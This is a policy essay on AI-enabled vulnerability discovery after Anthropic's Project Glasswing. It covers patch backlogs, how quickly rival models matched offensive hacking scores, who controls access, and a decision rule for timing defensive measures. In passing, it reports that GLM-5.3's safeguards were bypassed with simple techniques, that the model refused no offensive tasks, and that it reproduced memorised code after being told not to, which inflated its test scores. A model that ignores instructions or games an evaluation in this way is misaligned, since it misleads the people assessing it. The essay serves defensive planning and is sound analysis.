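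By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners also fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic's business customers, using a weaker model that was already on sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

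Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12 per cent.

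Even this may be too generous. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash for each finding, a code computed from the details that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who tracks the ledger, counted 202 repaired flaws in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries, but the number of repaired flaws had risen by only 15 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

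The ledger and the dashboard list almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, 5,083 and 5,087, so the difference in their repair counts must come from what each counts as repaired or from how promptly Anthropic records repairs. Poireault compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those. Comparing repairs with the flaws that maintainers know about is fairer and gives a repair rate of between 4 and 12 per cent.

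In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests had shown a large jump for Mythos Preview, but also for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Most of the delay came from a shortage of people. On average a serious flaw took two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company also could not keep up with checking its own findings, and sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities.

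According to Anthropic's figures, maintainers patched about 90 flaws a month after the April launch. At that pace they would need four years to deal with the rest of the reports, or two if half of those are duplicates or mistakes. The United States had a similar imbalance in 1947, when it had bombs in storage but hardly anyone who could assemble them. Somebody could have started paying and training more maintainers a year earlier, since that would not have required Mythos Preview.

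Patches also create a risk, because an attacker can study a published patch to work out the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Organisations that install updates slowly may therefore be less safe for a while after a patch comes out than before. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that attackers would gain disproportionately while security teams struggled with a flood of patches.

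### How soon others caught up

OpenAI also controls who can use its hacking models, and reserves Daybreak, its most advanced model for cyber work, for trusted partners. Its GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated attacks in one assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their most powerful models on their own services, where they can restrict use.

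A restriction of this kind gains time only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In a later Anthropic test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. If the test used the April version of Mythos, GLM-5.3 had almost matched it on this test about four months after that version was announced, and well before December 2026.

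Other tests, including Epoch AI's, put GLM-5.3 further behind. It completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, though Astra faced different attacks. Anthropic's forecast is therefore hard to score. "Many companies" could mean three or twenty, and "Mythos-class" could refer to writing attacks or to the whole range of hacking skills.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has come close to Daybreak too. Its open model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two hacking tests on simulated company networks, against 81 per cent for Daybreak, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* ("DeepSeek has matched OpenAI's closed model on some network-hacking tasks"). An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the lower price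 may matter more than the eight-point difference in tasks completed.

The developer of an open-weight model also has some control over when the buffer closes. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and held back the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher in Beijing, who thinks this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai also kept the model's most sensitive functions for vetted partners, as eWeek reports, and listed 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. These precautions weaken once people can download and modify the model. Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks, and Anthropic bypassed its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Still, the delay gave defenders in every country, including China, more time.

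### Who chooses the defenders

Restricted access also gives great power to whoever grants it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. In Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which of the world's software to protect first. It began mostly with large technology firms, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals and small public agencies with few defences. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, and its 200 or so partners are at most 0.1 per cent of that number.

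Anthropic can reply that it chose partners whose software others depend on. If Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. This is a good reason to start with them, but a hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates gains little.

If governments took over the choice, they could gain powers they would be slow to give up. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to permanently keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases, and tighten the rules as training got cheaper. The US government once tried to control encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back those controls, and online banking now depends on encryption.

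The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Toner wants only limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. A temporary restriction is easiest to defend if the company publishes its criteria for access, lets outsiders appeal, and sets a date on which it must justify continuing. Glasswing had security requirements for its partners but no fixed end date. In May Anthropic said it would make such models generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, which no company had yet developed.

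### Promises that depend on being ahead

A promise to hold back a model makes sense only while nobody else offers an equally capable model. After that, holding it back no longer denies attackers anything, and it keeps a useful tool from defenders outside the programme. A company that makes such a promise should decide at the start what it will do when a rival catches up.

A promise to pause development has a similar weakness if it applies only while the company is well ahead. The condition is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But the promise then lapses when the race is closest, and the company usually judges its own lead. If the promise requires a six-month lead, published estimates differ enough for the company to justify either keeping or dropping the promise. Naming the measure and an outside judge beforehand would remove much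 of that freedom.

How much time the leader gains by slowing down also depends on what the follower does. Suppose the follower is six months behind. If the leader stops for six months and the follower keeps its pace, the lead disappears. A follower that relies heavily on copying the leader would slow down too, and the leader would keep part of its lead. If both agree to advance at half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, which gives everyone twice as long to prepare for that.

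An agreement between the United States and China is therefore the surest way to lengthen the buffer, but it raises the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan, namely how to inspect each side and which side should act first. A narrower agreement might be easier, such as one in which both governments ask developers to wait a fixed period between testing a model for dangerous skills and publishing its parameters. Outsiders could check whether a developer had waited, because they would know when the model became available to download.

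### When to finish

A planner who cannot know when the rival will catch up can still choose a sensible deadline. Let a be the loss, in money, mistakes and neglected work, from finishing a protective measure one month sooner. Let b be the loss from each month in which the rival has the capability but the measure is not ready. Let F(t) be the chance that the rival has caught up by month t.

Putting off completion by one more month saves a for certain. It costs b only if the rival has already caught up, so on average it costs b × F(t). Waiting is worthwhile while that average is below a, and the best time to finish is when the two are equal:

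F(t) = a / b

If a is greater than b, the measure is never worth hurrying.

If a = 1 and b = 10, the planner should finish when there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has caught up. In an invented example, the rival is equally likely to catch up at any time between 6 and 26 months from now. The middle of that range is month 16, but the chance reaches 10 per cent in month 8. The table shows the penalty for several finishing dates, with the penalty for haste counted from month 16.

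| Finish in month | Cost of haste | Average cost of exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 | 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Aiming for the middle date is by far the worst of these choices, because the planner then has an even chance of being late, and being late does serious harm. The CIA encouraged this mistake by giving officials a "most probable" date in its forecasts. The rule is a simplification, because a half-finished repair programme already protects some people and the first month of exposure may be the most dangerous. It also applies to one measure at a time. If the burden of hurrying a measure is half the harm of the exposure it prevents, that measure can wait until the middle date.

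### Halving the forecast

In 1948, American analysts predicted that the Soviets would take about twice as long to get the bomb, counting from the Trinity test, as they actually did. If today's forecasts were too long by the same factor, the invented range would shrink to between 3 and 13 months, and the chance that the rival had caught up would reach 10 per cent in month 4. The times in this table are also invented, and the table assumes that all the work starts now and that a = 1 and b = 10 for every measure.

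| Measure | Months needed | Ready by month 8? | Ready by month 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle who decides and who pays | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tighten log-in rules and keep full records of network activity | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Repair the worst flaws at large software firms | 4 | Yes | Just |
| Train security staff for hospitals and utilities | 7 | Yes | No |
| Plan and rehearse restarting the power grid | 8 | Just | No |
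| Replace equipment that no longer gets updates | 24 | No | No |

This is a stress test, not a calibrated correction, because the factor comes from one rival and one weapon, and American officials made the opposite mistake about Germany and about Soviet missiles. It is useful because it shows which measures depend on the forecast being right, in this case the training and the rehearsals.

The same numbers give a rough threshold for acting on the halved range. Finishing in month 4 instead of month 8 wastes 3 units if the original range is right but saves 8 if the halved range is right. Of those two dates, the planner should choose month 4 if they give the halved range more than a 3 in 11 chance (about 27 per cent) of being right. So a government can think a forecast is probably correct and still have good reason to plan for an earlier date.

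### Starting before the date is known

The slow measures should start first, if they are worth hurrying. To replace old equipment by month 8, the government in the example needed to begin 16 months ago. It should still begin now, starting with the equipment whose failure would do the most harm, because protection will still be needed after a rival catches up. Quick measures can wait a little, but decisions about authority and funding should not, since everything else depends on them.

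Governments and companies should also set triggers in advance, so that a test result leads to action without a new argument. For example, a government might commit to releasing emergency money for hospitals and shortening the deadlines for installing patches once an open-weight model writes working attacks in 10 per cent of attempts on a stated test. GLM-5.3, which scored 12 per cent, would have set off that trigger. Without such triggers, officials are likely to wait for a disaster, as Congress did with civil defence.

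A trigger works only if the forecast behind it names the capability, the test and who must have access. People can score a forecast about "a model that can take over this simulated network in one of ten attempts, and that anyone can download", but not one about "Mythos-class models". The test should also record more than success. In separate trials, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory after being told not to, so counting only its correct answers would overstate its skill.

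Monitoring has to be in place before the event it is meant to detect, as the Air Force's was before Joe-1. For AI, Bernardi and colleagues recommend testing models before release, releasing them in stages so that developers can watch how people use them, and requiring incident reports. Each method can catch something the others miss. For example, a test can show that a model can attack a hospital, but only an incident report shows that somebody has used it to do so.

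Planners who ignore the drawbacks of these measures will hurry too much. Glasswing's flood of unchecked reports took up time that people like Stenberg could have spent repairing real flaws. Rushed protection may also become obsolete, as city shelters would have after the hydrogen bomb. In government, the danger is greatest when officials put off using AI for years and then adopt it in a panic. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders exploit government systems, put unsafe AI into use and leave less time for safety research. It proposes assembling emergency teams of AI experts beforehand, which government agencies could borrow in a crisis, and preparing a short list of mistakes to avoid.
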